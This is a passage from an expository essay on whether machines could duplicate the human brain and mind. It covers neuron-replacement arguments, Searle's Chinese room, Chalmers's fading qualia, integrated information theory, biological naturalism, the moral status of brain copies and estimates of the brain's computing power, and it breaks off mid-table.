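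Their argument is stronger in practice. Nobody can simulate every molecule in a kitchen, so programmers must choose what to leave out, which requires judging what is relevant. A learning program can do some of that work. Jaeger and colleagues maintain that algorithms can solve only problems that their rules already contain "explicitly or implicitly". The word "implicitly" makes this hard to test, because whenever a program solves a problem its makers never imagined, one can say that the solution was implicit in its rules.

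The argument also leaves open whether engineers could build something that maintains itself and has to find its own energy. Jaeger and colleagues use "machine" for a physical implementation of an algorithm, so they might not call it a machine. Chalmers would, because his definition requires only lawful parts.

### One replacement neuron

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role and not by its material. Most functionalists add that different materials could fill the same role, an idea called multiple realizability. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) argues that this second claim does not follow from the first. Her reason is that a part's function limits what it can be made of, and neurons do so much that perhaps only something very like a neuron could do it all. She is therefore challenging the premise that engineers can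 make a different part with the same effects.

In 1980 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing brain cells with chips that had the same inputs and outputs. He thought that the patient would probably keep right on talking. To see what Cao finds wrong with this, take one neuron in the part of the cortex that helps to control the arm:

| What the neuron does | What a replacement would need | How soon a failure might show |
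|---|---|---|
| Fires when its combined input is strong enough | Thousands of input contacts | Under a second |
| Fires at the right moment | Delays matched to milliseconds | Under a second |
| Processes signals separately in its dendrites | Many small processors instead of one | Seconds |
| Responds to neuromodulators such as dopamine | Chemical sensors | Seconds to hours |
| Exchanges signals with glial cells and blood vessels | Chemical sensors and outputs | Seconds to hours |
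| Releases gases such as nitric oxide, which spread to nearby cells | A chemical supply | Minutes to days |
| Uses and releases energy-carrying molecules that also act as signals | Something that affects the same receptors | Hours |
| Strengthens, weakens and grows connections | Links that change with use | Hours to years |
| Looks greyish-pink | Nothing | Never |

If surgeons replaced only this neuron, probably none of the failures would show, because people lose neurons without noticing. A more useful case to consider is millions of replacements that all lack the same function.

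The first two rows matter because the arm would move wrongly or not at all. The third row changes what counts as the part. Cao points out that a dendrite can produce its own local spikes and release neurotransmitter without the cell body firing. A chip that copied only the main output would miss those signals, but more processors could solve this design problem.

Chemical signals are hard to dismiss because one chemical can serve several functions. Dopamine carries information about rewards, but it also helps to control movement and blood flow in the brain. Some patients with Parkinson's disease who take drugs to replace lost dopamine develop a gambling disorder, so a change meant for one function can alter another. Experiments published in 2016 showed that astrocytes, a star-shaped type of glial cell, directly affect how fruit flies move towards smells and respond when startled. In 2013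 researchers found that adult mice learned better after receiving human glial cells. The mouse experiment supports both sides of the debate, because it shows that glia affect behaviour and that a brain can work with parts from another species.

The brain's chemistry is closely connected with its signalling, as the molecule ATP shows. Cells use ATP as their main supply of energy, but neurons also have receptors for it and for adenosine, one of its breakdown products. Adenosine builds up during waking hours and makes people sleepy, and coffee keeps them awake by blocking its receptors. If an engineer built a replacement cell that released guanosine, a similar molecule, the neighbouring cells would receive the wrong signal, according to Cao. Neurons have receptors for guanosine too, but its effects only partly overlap with those of adenosine.

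This is a serious obstacle to putting a chip among living cells. It is less serious if the whole brain is artificial, because there are no living receptors that need the actual chemical. A number in a computer could stand for the level of adenosine, as long as it slowed the simulated neurons in the right way. The row for connections is different, because a copy whose connections could not change would form no lasting memories. Cao allows that we may be able to ignore such changes when copying a few hundred milliseconds of activity, but most goals take longer than that to achieve.

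### Whether a coarser copy would do

Cao objects that an artificial brain might require more computation than is possible in practice. Simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. If every molecular detail matters, the computation required could grow until no computer could do it in the available time and space. But if one number per small region captures what adenosine does to behaviour, simulating that effect takes very little computation. The disagreement is about whether the brain has the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom's plan assumes.

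*Is the mind a program?* gives a reason to doubt that brains separate software from hardware. Engineers keep a computer's software separate from the physics of its chips, which takes extra energy. There was no evolutionary pressure for brains to do the same. New mechanisms evolve by using whatever processes are already there, so computation and physics become entangled.

There is also evidence against this view. A brain has to keep working while its proteins wear out and its temperature varies, which favours designs that tolerate differences in detail. In 2004 Astrid Prinz and colleagues simulated millions of versions of a small circuit that produces a rhythm in the stomachs of lobsters and crabs. Many versions gave the right rhythm. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* (2023) reproduces two whose cells and synapses had very different properties but whose activity was very similar. A copy of the circuit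 could apparently get many details wrong and still produce the right rhythm. This is encouraging for attempts to copy a brain coarsely, but the simulated circuit has only a few cells and one simple job. Circuits that look alike under normal conditions can also behave differently in unusual heat.

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta compares such patterns to a tornado, which keeps its spiral shape while the air in it changes. Cao likes the idea but doubts that brains have many patterns at this middle level that other materials could reproduce. Her doubt is about the whole range of an ordinary person's mental life. She is agnostic or even optimistic about narrow abilities, such as recognising objects in pictures or words in speech, and mentions artificial neural networks as relatively successful alternatives. That is a large concession on whether machines can be intelligent, since a machine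 could achieve many goals by combining narrow abilities.

Other functionalists would relax the standard much further. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that thinking depends only on how the brain's inputs from the senses affect its outputs to the body. If you believe that voles are mammals, then so does a robot whose artificial brain responds to the same inputs with the same outputs as yours, even if its internal wiring is different. On this view, adenosine matters because it makes people yawn and lose concentration, and anything else that had those effects at the right times could replace it. The standard is still demanding, because the copy would have to learn, tire and respond as quickly as a person.

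Pelczar also mentions a man whose case French doctors reported in 2007. Fluid filled most of his skull and had pressed his brain into a thin layer, but he was married with two children and worked as a civil servant. His IQ was 75. The pressure may have squeezed many of his neurons together without killing them, so the case shows that a brain can tolerate a drastic change of shape, but not how few neurons a person needs.

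### Metabolism and brain waves

Godfrey-Smith, who credits Cao with changing his mind on these questions, thinks that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate makes no sense. Functions can be more or less alike. Godfrey-Smith (2023) points out in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* that a part that responds a millisecond late does the same thing on a rough description but not on a finer one. If surgeons replaced a brain one cell at a time, such differences would add up, and the patient's behaviour would change at least slightly.

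Chalmers replies, much as Sandberg and Bostrom do, that a replacement neuron's errors only need to be smaller than the original neuron's own noise. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons also change whenever they are used, and that the effects build up over time. He is right that the copy and the original would diverge. But the claim that machines can duplicate brains requires only a copy that changes in the same kinds of ways as a brain, which would still be difficult to build.

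Godfrey-Smith's deeper reason for doubting the match between brains and computers is metabolism, the chemical activity that keeps cells alive. Inside a cell, water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second, and the cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions. Its parts change continually through use, and the brain uses some of these changes to learn. Engineers, by contrast, design computer chips to change as little as possible except when a program requires it. Godfrey-Smith concludes that ordinary computers can share only the coarse-grained functions of a brain.

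He thinks a robot without a metabolism can really perceive, learn and remember, though in a different way from an animal. His view therefore hardly counts against the possibility of intelligent machines, but he doubts whether such a machine would have experiences like ours.

Daniel Dennett suggested that metabolism might matter to intelligence because neurons have to compete for energy, and the competition may shape how they work together. *questioning computationalism* describes initial bafflement at this idea, since programmers can simulate competition in software. Genetic algorithms, which improve solutions by letting them compete and recombine, have done so for decades. That reply works only if the benefit comes from the competition rather than from some other feature of neurons' need for energy, but nobody has identified such a feature.

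Godfrey-Smith also emphasises brain waves, rhythms in which the electrical activity of many neurons rises and falls together. They come partly from movements of charged atoms too weak to trigger a spike. In an experiment he describes, researchers showed fruit flies a large object and a small one, flickering at different rates. Flies usually prefer the larger object, and its flicker rhythm showed up more strongly in their brains. The researchers then used light to switch on a reward circuit so that the flies associated the small object with reward. Afterwards the flies were more likely to attend to the small object, and a faster rhythm that the brain produces by itself synchronised with that object's flicker.

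The experiment links brain waves to attention in an animal with only about 200,000 neurons. It doesn't show whether the waves do anything or are a by-product of neurons working together. Chips that sent the right spikes but moved no charged atoms would gradually weaken the waves as more chips replaced neurons. If the waves do affect neurons, engineers would have to add the missing currents, and programmers would have to include the currents' effects in a simulation. Ned Block raised a different problem in a question to Godfrey-Smith. If the waves matter so much, the flicker of electric lights might be expected to disturb our experience, but it has no obvious effect. Godfrey-Smith called that a good question.

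### The brain's twenty watts

Thagard's objection, which he published in 2022, concerns energy. The theory of Turing machines ignores it, but every real computer and brain needs a supply. His argument runs as follows:

1. Real information processing depends on energy.
2. Energy depends on the material that a system is made of.
3. So information processing depends on material.
4. So substrate independence, the claim that minds can exist in different materials if the organisation is right, is false.

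Thagard admits that this is not a strict proof. "Depends on" can mean many things. A journey depends on fuel, and the type of fuel depends on the engine, but a petrol car and an electric car can both reach the same town. Energy requirements would refute substrate independence only if they differed so much that just one material could support intelligence at all.

Brains and computers do differ enormously in how much energy they need. A human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight and uses about 20 per cent of its energy, which is about 20 watts, or 410 kilocalories a day. Chris Eliasmith and Terrence Stewart estimated in 2020 that an artificial neural network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on the computers of the time, 25 million times what the brain uses. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $1.2 million a day.

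That is very inefficient, but a large power station could supply enough power. The ratio also depends heavily on the hardware. Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons, save energy by keeping memory close to the processing and by sending signals only when a unit fires. IBM's TrueNorth chip has a million artificial neurons and runs on 70 milliwatts. Enough of these chips for 86 billion neurons would use about 6 kilowatts, or 300 times the power of a brain. This comparison favors the chip, which has far fewer connections per neuron than the cortex and leaves out most of the functions in the table above. Even so, changing the hardware removes most of the difference, so the material greatly affects how much energy the task needs but doesn't make it impossible.

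Such chips also make it harder to say what counts as a copy of a brain. Brinz (2026), in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, argues that a simulation shares only a mathematical structure with the brain, and that duplicating a brain requires more. A chip with physical units that signal to one another is more like a brain than a list of numbers in an ordinary computer's memory is, and it may avoid some of the drawbacks that Cao and Thagard describe.

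Energy certainly limited what evolution could produce. Thagard cites the theory that our ancestors could support larger brains only after they learned to cook, because cooked food yields more energy for less effort. An animal that needed half a gigawatt would starve. A machine connected to a power grid is limited instead by the cost of electricity, which its owners may be willing to pay.

The objection is much stronger against replacing a living brain piece by piece inside the skull, where 6 kilowatts of heat would kill the patient. Thagard compares this with the artificial heart. Surgeons first implanted the Jarvik heart in a patient in 1982, but forty years later artificial hearts were still only temporary replacements because of problems with immune reaction, durability and power supply. They do pump blood, though, and a heart has a far simpler job than a brain. Thagard thinks substrate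 independence fails in important real cases, but he does not conclude that AI is impossible. He thinks only further research can show which human thought processes a computer could carry out.

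## The view that a working copy of a brain might have no mind

Suppose engineers overcome all these obstacles and build a copy that behaves exactly as the original brain would. It recognises old friends, complains of headaches and holds a job. Some philosophers and neuroscientists think it might still understand and feel nothing. If they are right, the machine would still be intelligent by McCarthy's definition, but the engineers would not have reproduced everything a brain does, because brains also produce experiences.

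### Searle's room and his water pipes

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but he uses the rules to choose which symbols to send out in response to those that come in, going only by their shapes. People outside find his answers as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

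Critics replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But a machine can lack an ability that the system it is running has, as Grinberg's 4004 does, and the same might be true of the man. Searle therefore can't rule out understanding in the system by asking the man, though this doesn't show that the system understands Chinese.

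Other critics proposed a program that simulates every firing at every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle found this odd coming from supporters of AI, who had said that we can know how the mind works without knowing how the brain works. He then imagined the man operating a huge set of water pipes instead of a computer, with each connection corresponding to a synapse. When Chinese symbols arrive, the man looks up which valves to turn, and after he has turned them all, the answer comes out of the pipes. Searle thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. In his view the program is "simulating the wrong things about the brain", because it copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding.

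The pipes are hard to imagine at their true scale. If a brain has 150 trillion synapses and each is active about once a second, the man must turn 150 trillion valves for every second of the speaker's thought. At one valve a second, that would take him nearly five million years. Anyone who pictures him at work imagines a man turning only a few taps, so it is not surprising that they see no understanding.

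Churchland and Churchland made a related point in *Could a Machine Think?* using an analogy with light. Suppose someone waved a magnet in a dark room to refute the theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The room would stay dark because the magnet's waves have far too low a frequency to see, but the theory would still be true. The Churchlands nevertheless agreed with Searle that traditional AI programs were unlikely to be conscious. They had more hope for systems that mimic the brain.

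### Simulating and duplicating

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle wrote that computers can simulate brains in the same sense that they can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. But a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and simulating the chemistry of lactation doesn't produce milk. To produce the real thing, engineers would have to duplicate its causes, not just describe them.

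Searle thought that an artificial machine might think, since people are machines and people think. He held that an artificial nervous system with neurons, axons and dendrites sufficiently like ours would think, and that one with a different chemistry might too. He compared the question about chemistry to whether photosynthesis can happen without chlorophyll, which only experiments can answer. He therefore accepted the duplication claim when the copy is a device with the right causal powers, but rejected it when the copy is a program.

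Searle never said which causal powers matter, so nobody can tell whether a brain built from chips would have them. His comparisons don't settle the matter either, because functionalists can choose others. A simulated pocket calculator, for example, really adds. If understanding is more like adding than like making milk, a good enough simulation of it would be real understanding. Searle would reply that the calculator doesn't add in the way a person does, because it doesn't know that "4" means 4. The two sides would then be disagreeing about the point the comparison was supposed to decide.

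### The nation of China

Ned Block, who devised the table of conversations, described another strange copy of a brain in 1978. He imagined the people of China agreeing to act as a brain for an hour. Each person has a two-way radio and follows a simple rule about when to signal and to whom, and some of the radios connect to an artificial body. If the rules are right, the network of people has the same functional organisation as a brain. With today's population of about 1.4 billion, each person would have to stand in for about 60 neurons. Block found it bizarre to suppose that the crowd would have a mind in addition to those of its members.

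In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) replied that it seems just as bizarre that 100 billion neurons should produce experience, and yet they do. He thought neither side could win by appealing to intuition. His own argument begins with a brain that everybody agrees is conscious and changes it a little at a time.

### Fading qualia

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks or a headache hurts. Chalmers supposes, for the sake of argument, that a silicon robot has exactly his functional organisation but no qualia. Functional organisation, as he uses the term, is a list of a system's parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on the inputs. The description must be detailed enough to determine everything the system would do or say. Chalmers takes the parts to be neurons,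 and would add glial cells if they turned out to matter.

In this thought experiment, surgeons turn Chalmers into the robot while he watches a basketball game with a throbbing headache. They change the material he is made of but keep his functional organisation fixed, so what he does and says never changes.

| Neurons replaced | How the chips connect | His experience, if the robot has none |
|---|---|---|
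| None | No chips | Bright red and yellow uniforms, a throbbing headache |
| One | Converters turn the neighbours' electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, and back again | Presumably the same |
| Two neighbours | A digital link joins the two chips, with converters only where they meet living cells | Presumably the same |
| About half | Converters remain along the border between chips and living tissue | Either much fainter or already gone |
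| All | Converters remain only where the chips meet the body | None |

The experience has to disappear at some point during the replacement. If it disappeared all at once, replacing one neuron would end a whole field of experience. The surgeons could turn it on and off by swapping that one cell back and forth, and a finer version of the experiment might trace the change to a few molecules. Chalmers considers this very implausible because the known basic laws of nature don't contain such jumps.

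The alternative is that the experience fades. Chalmers calls the halfway patient Joe. Joe talks about bright red uniforms but sees tepid pink, and he complains of a throbbing headache when he has only the mildest twinge. He is awake, sensible and paying attention, yet wrong about almost everything he feels. People who are blind and deny it are also badly wrong about their experience, but unlike Joe's, their judgement is impaired. Experience also fades as people fall asleep, but their abilities fade with it. Chalmers finds it far more likely that Joe's experience never faded, in which case the finished robot is conscious too.

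In 1992, Searle imagined that a patient whose neurons were being replaced by chips would know what was happening. The patient would try to shout that they were going blind, but would hear their own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that the patient's belief that they were going blind would have to be somewhere in the brain. But the remaining neurons and the chips are doing just what they would have done if the patient were enjoying a game, so no part of the brain could contain the patient's horror.

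He then applies the argument to Block's and Searle's examples. The surgeons could replace each neuron with a tiny person instead of a chip, and the result would resemble Block's nation of China. The tiny people could then take over one another's jobs, keeping written notes, until one person was doing all the work, much like in Searle's Chinese room. If experience survives every step, the system in the room has experiences, though the person shuffling the notes does not share them.

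### Dancing qualia

So far the argument shows at most that the robot has experiences of some kind. The robot might still see blue where Chalmers sees red. To rule this out, he imagines replacing the brain in ten equal steps. Red and blue are too different to be linked by ten unnoticeable changes, so the experiences at at least two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably, although only a tenth of the brain differs between them.

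A surgeon builds a silicon version of that tenth and installs it beside the living tissue, with a switch to choose which is in control. When the surgeon flips the switch, an apple on the desk should change colour in the patient's experience. Flipping it back and forth should make the colours alternate. But the patient's functional organisation is the same in both positions, so the patient cannot react or even form the thought that something odd has happened. Chalmers finds this harder to accept than fading, because the change is large and sudden and the patient may be giving it full attention. If such unnoticed changes were possible, they could be happening to all of us now, since the molecules in our neurons change constantly while the neurons go on doing the same jobs.

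The argument doesn't exclude shifts in shade too small to notice. It also leaves open whether speed affects experience, because a surgeon can't swap in a circuit that runs a thousand times slower than its neighbours. Chalmers thinks it would be odd if speed changed experience when nothing else could.

### What the replacement argument takes for granted

Both arguments begin with a chip that does everything the neuron did. Chalmers sees no reason why this should be impossible in principle, but he doesn't try to show that such a chip can exist. He says that if silicon can't do a neuron's job, there is no silicon duplicate and his principle doesn't apply. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is consistent with laws of nature that allow only neurons, glia and similar cells to have the required organisation. So if Cao and Thagard are right about how hard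 neurons are to replace, Chalmers could be right too, but his conclusion might not apply to any machine we could build. The principle also guarantees nothing about a rough copy that behaves only approximately like the original.

Even if the chip works perfectly, there is a serious objection about the patient's testimony, the strongest of those that remain. The experiment is designed so that the patient will report no change, whatever happens to the experience. Chalmers must therefore also assume that a rational, attentive person would notice a large change. The philosopher Schwitzgebel (2010) doubts this in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*. He sees nothing absurd in the idea that introspection would miss a real difference if the front of the brain received exactly the same signals as before. We know that people are usually right about vivid experiences, but we have learned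 this only from people with brains made of neurons, so a sceptic who already distrusts the robot's reports has little reason to trust Joe's.

This also limits what a real operation could show. Chalmers and his critics both predict that he would wake up from it and report a constant shade of red, though Chalmers thinks this evidence would be hard to dispute.

Other objections concern how the experience disappears. In an abstract listed by PhilArchive, Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez (2024) warn against assuming that only an abrupt change in a system's parts can produce an abrupt change in the whole. A light switch snaps over even if you press it slowly. Chalmers answers that such jumps are really very steep slopes with stages in between, so Joe's case still arises. But if the steep part covered only a few of the brain's 86 billion neurons, cases like Joe's would be very rare, and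 it would be less strange that he was wrong. Mogensen's own objection assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries and that conscious brain activity is holistic. A patient might then go from definitely conscious to borderline without ever seeing a paler red.

Chalmers offered the argument as a reason to find one view more plausible than another, not as a proof, and as a reason it still has some force. Anyone who thinks the robot feels nothing has to accept that a person's experience could fade without any change in what the person thinks, says or remembers.

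### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) supports Searle's verdict on programs, but for different reasons. It starts from experience. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025) lists the features that IIT attributes to every experience: it exists for the one who has it, and it is specific, unitary, definite and structured. The theory requires a conscious physical system to have matching features in the way its parts affect one another.

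To be unitary, a system must do more as a whole than its parts would do separately. Φ (phi) measures how much more. As Tononi and Koch (2015) explain in *Consciousness*, a theorist works out what each possible state of the system reveals about the states before and after it, then looks for the cut through the system that destroys the least of this information. Φ is the amount lost at that cut. Suppose a system has two units that are each on or off. If each copies the other's last state, any cut between them destroys information, so Φ is above zero. Φ is zero if each copies only its own last state, because a cut between them then changes nothing. When systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. This rules out a mind for the nation of China, because each citizen's brain is far more integrated than the crowd.

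IIT explains some facts about brains well. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, has more neurons than the cortex but contributes little to consciousness, and it consists of small modules that work largely independently. When experimenters send magnetic pulses into the brains of conscious people, the cortex responds with a complicated pattern that spreads widely. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, the response stays local or becomes uniform. These results connect integration with consciousness in brains, but they don't show that the two are the same thing, and none of them comes from a computer.

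Tononi and Koch apply the theory to a computer that simulates a human brain down to the biophysics of its synapses. Only the transistors count, because they are real and the simulated neurons are not, just as a simulated star doesn't bend the space around the computer. But each transistor connects to only a few others, so Tononi and Koch suspect that the machine would break up into many tiny systems, each with hardly any Φ, and would experience next to nothing, whatever it said. The theory doesn't rule out consciousness in silicon. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain whose parts affected one another much as ours do would be conscious in the same sense as we are.

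### Four gates and 117 gates

A full-sized computer is far too big for anyone to calculate its integrated information (Φ), so Findlay, Marshall, Tononi, Koch and colleagues (2024) analysed a tiny one in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*. They designed a simple stored-program computer that could do everything done by PQRS, a system of four logic gates. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes the comparison. PQRS forms a single whole with Φ above zero, while the computer, which needs 117 gates, has a Φ of zero when taken as a whole. Some of the computer's parts, such as the clock and the memory registers, have a little integrated information, but the amounts stay the same whichever system the computer is simulating.

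Findlay and colleagues conclude that two systems can be functionally equivalent without having equivalent experiences, whatever the simulated system does. Their example makes IIT's consequences unusually clear, but it can't support the theory, because someone who rejects IIT will accept the arithmetic and deny that it measures experience.

If surgeons replaced each neuron with its own chip and kept the brain's layout, Tononi and Chalmers might both call the result conscious. If the surgeons then merged the chips into one computer that did each chip's job in turn, Chalmers would expect the experience to continue and Tononi would expect it to vanish. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses gradual replacement to argue against Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) for this kind of reason. Tononi and Koch are at least consistent, because IIT already predicts sudden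 changes. They expect that if someone slowly weakened the 200 million fibres that join the two halves of the brain, one more minimal change would at some point split a single mind into two.

IIT has serious problems of its own. It implies that devices as simple as a light sensor with a memory are slightly conscious, which Tononi accepts. Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, objects that it also implies enormous amounts of consciousness in systems that nobody thinks are conscious, such as a large circuit that only applies a simple error-correcting code. IIT is also hard to test. Engineers can convert any network with feedback into a larger one in which signals only move forwards and which produces the same outputs over a limited number of steps. The larger network has a Φ of zero, but no test of behaviour could show that the two differ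 in consciousness. Tononi and Koch suggest connecting a brain-like microcircuit to one's own brain to see whether experience changes. But if the circuit did the same job as the tissue it replaced, the volunteer would say that nothing had changed, just as Chalmers's patient does.

### Views that tie consciousness to life

Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on properties of living systems that running a program does not supply. Searle named the view, and Seth (2025) defends it more fully in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Seth thinks the brain constantly predicts the signals from its senses and its body, and uses these predictions to keep the body within the limits it needs to stay alive. In his view, emotions and moods are what this regulation feels like from the inside. The regulation extends down to the metabolism of individual cells,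 and a program that simulates metabolism doesn't keep anything alive. Seth thinks real artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trends but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

Commentators on the article disagreed about how much of its argument to accept. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomed the biological approach but called Seth's reliance on prediction "probably a wrong turn". Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, noted that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. If so, a machine that wasn't alive could have them, and Seth's case would count against today's computers without showing that life is necessary for consciousness. *Diverse Intelligence* goes further, arguing from hybrids of evolved and engineered materials that we are very unlikely to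 find convincing limits on what can be conscious.

Block returned to the subject in his 2025 article *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, which he discussed on the podcast Mindscape in January 2026. He distinguishes a role from whatever fills it. For example, a wine glass and a biscuit both fill the role of being fragile, because they break when struck, but they do so through quite different internal structures. A computer might fill the same computational roles as a brain, but consciousness might depend on the biological mechanisms that fill them in us. Block points out that a sophisticated AI system looks like a better candidate for consciousness than a simple animal if roles matter most, but a worse one if mechanisms do. He doesn't know which mechanisms would matter, so his argument gives a reason to doubt functionalism but no theory to replace it.

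Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru accept that the brain computes but deny that its computation can be separated from its material. They call this view biological computationalism in *On biological and artificial consciousness* (2025). Neurons fire in discrete spikes, but within electrical and chemical fields that vary continuously. Processes at different scales affect one another, so no one level can be isolated as the program, and a limited energy supply influences all these processes. Closer to Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism* quotes their slogan that "the substrate is the algorithm". Research in Estonia (2026) describes the resulting task as finding the right kind of computing matter instead of the right program. Such matter needn't be alive. Milinkovic told The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists rethink consciousness in the age of intelligent machines* that synthetic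 consciousness, if it is possible, will require new forms of hardware, and mentioned experimental devices that compute with moving ions and fluids.

These biological accounts describe real differences between brains and computers, but the differences don't by themselves show that experience depends on them. Nobody has explained, for example, why having more energy available would make a brain feel less. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* notes that a simulated process can differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function.

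### A current functionalist reply

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, address the objection that a simulated brain is no more conscious than simulated water is wet. They agree that some simulations depend entirely on a user's interpretation. A row of numbers represents a storm because a meteorologist reads it as air pressures and wind speeds. For consciousness, however, they require the relevant states to be real differences inside the machine, so that interfering with them changes what it does next. Interfering with one internal part must also affect the other parts as it would in the brain.

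Block's table of conversations fails the second requirement because it gives the right replies without anything like the right internal workings. An earlier version of Kanai and Ma's theory was based only on inputs and outputs, so under it a complete enough table was equivalent to a brain.

Kanai and Ma conclude that if consciousness depends on this internal organisation, anything that has the organisation is conscious, whether or not people call it a simulation. They acknowledge how much depends on that condition. They don't claim that today's computers qualify, or that they have refuted every view on which the material matters. But their argument shows that the water comparison is not enough by itself. A critic has to name something relevant that the simulation lacks, as Tononi does with integrated information and Seth does with life.

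An emulation on an ordinary computer is still a hard case. Suppose a programmer raises the stored number that stands for one neuron's voltage, and the numbers for its neighbours then change just as the real neurons' voltages would. A functionalist can call this real causal organisation, since the programmer changed something physical in the machine and physical effects followed. Tononi and Koch start from the transistors, whose connections look nothing like the brain's, and find no unified system there. The two sides agree on what the computer does but disagree about which of its causes and effects matter for experience, and no experiment so far bears directly on that.

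### The moral status of a copy

Most people think that a being that can suffer deserves some protection for its own sake. Whether a brain copy deserves that protection therefore depends on which view of the mind is right, and often on the hardware that runs the copy.

| View | Program on an ordinary computer | Chips laid out like a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | The same claim as the original person, if the copy is detailed enough | The same |
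| Searle | None | Only if the chips have the brain's causal powers |
| Tononi and Koch | Almost none | Possibly the same as a person |
| Seth | Probably none | A stronger case, especially if the system is also life-like |
| Milinkovic and Aru | Probably none | Depends on whether the chips' physics works like the brain's |

The practical differences between these views are large. If Chalmers is right, deleting the only copy of someone is much like killing a person, but moving a running copy to a different computer is harmless. If IIT is right, moving the copy from brain-like chips to an ordinary server would end its experience, even though it would keep behaving the same way. If Searle is right, a dying woman who pays for a program to replace her brain gets one that acts like her but has no mind.

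*Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* warns that mistakes in either direction would do severe harm. Denying consciousness to copies that have it would create "a new class of sentient slaves", while attributing it to copies that lack it would take care and money away from beings that can suffer. Asking the copy would not help much, because an exact copy of a person would insist that it was conscious in either case.

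## How much hardware human-level intelligence needs

A machine needs enough speed and memory to behave intelligently in a useful amount of time, whether or not it can have experiences. Nobody knows the minimum, because nobody knows the most efficient possible program. But human brains and current AI systems both give evidence about how much is enough in practice. Brains work with a limited number of cells and signals, and AI systems now do work that only people could do a few years ago.

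### Counting synapses and spikes

Most estimates of the brain's computing power multiply three numbers: how many synapses it has, how many spikes reach an average synapse each second, and how many arithmetic steps a computer needs to compute the effect of one spike. The result is in floating-point operations (arithmetic steps on decimal numbers) per second, or FLOP/s.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
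| Synapses | 100 trillion | 150 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Operations per spike | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| FLOP/s | 10<sup>13</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>17</sup> |

The high estimate is 10,000 times the low one. Counts of synapses differ, and electrodes tend to pick up busy neurons and miss quiet ones, so recordings can overstate the average firing rate. The number of operations per spike is the hardest to settle because it depends on which parts of a synapse's behaviour matter. One addition per spike is enough for a point neuron, but modelling a synapse that weakens with heavy use and strengthens as the animal learns takes more.

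Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, examined this method and three others for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and consulted more than 30 experts. Counting synapses gave a range of about 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Overall, Carlsmith concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. Because this estimate is for performing tasks, a computer that fast might still be far too slow to emulate a human brain.

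The hardware needed also depends on how programmers organise the simulation. Many simulators update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived. At ten operations per update, simulating 150 trillion synapses this way takes 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, a thousand times the middle estimate for the same brain.

### Estimates from the retina and from heat

In a 1998 article, Moravec based his estimate on the retina instead of counting synapses. He chose the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had written programs that do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in the image, roughly ten times a second. In Moravec's experience with robot vision, each detection took a computer about 100 instructions, so matching the retina would take 10<sup>9</sup> instructions a second. A whole brain is about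 75,000 times as heavy as the nerve tissue in a retina. Moravec rounded this up to 100,000 and arrived at 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second for the whole brain.

This method has the advantage of measuring useful work regardless of how the cells do it. Its weakness is that it scales by weight, and a gram of cortex may do more or less computing than a gram of retina. The retina also does more than detect edges and movement.

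Carlsmith also considered a limit from physics. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules of heat, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. A computer normally erases many bits in each arithmetic step, so Carlsmith thought it unlikely that matching the brain would take more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. The requirement could still be higher, because a digital computer might need many steps to imitate a physical process in which the brain erases nothing.

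### Why the estimates run from 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup>

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report gave much higher figures for most levels of detail, because they were asking what it would take to emulate a brain in real time:

| Estimate | What the computer has to do | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
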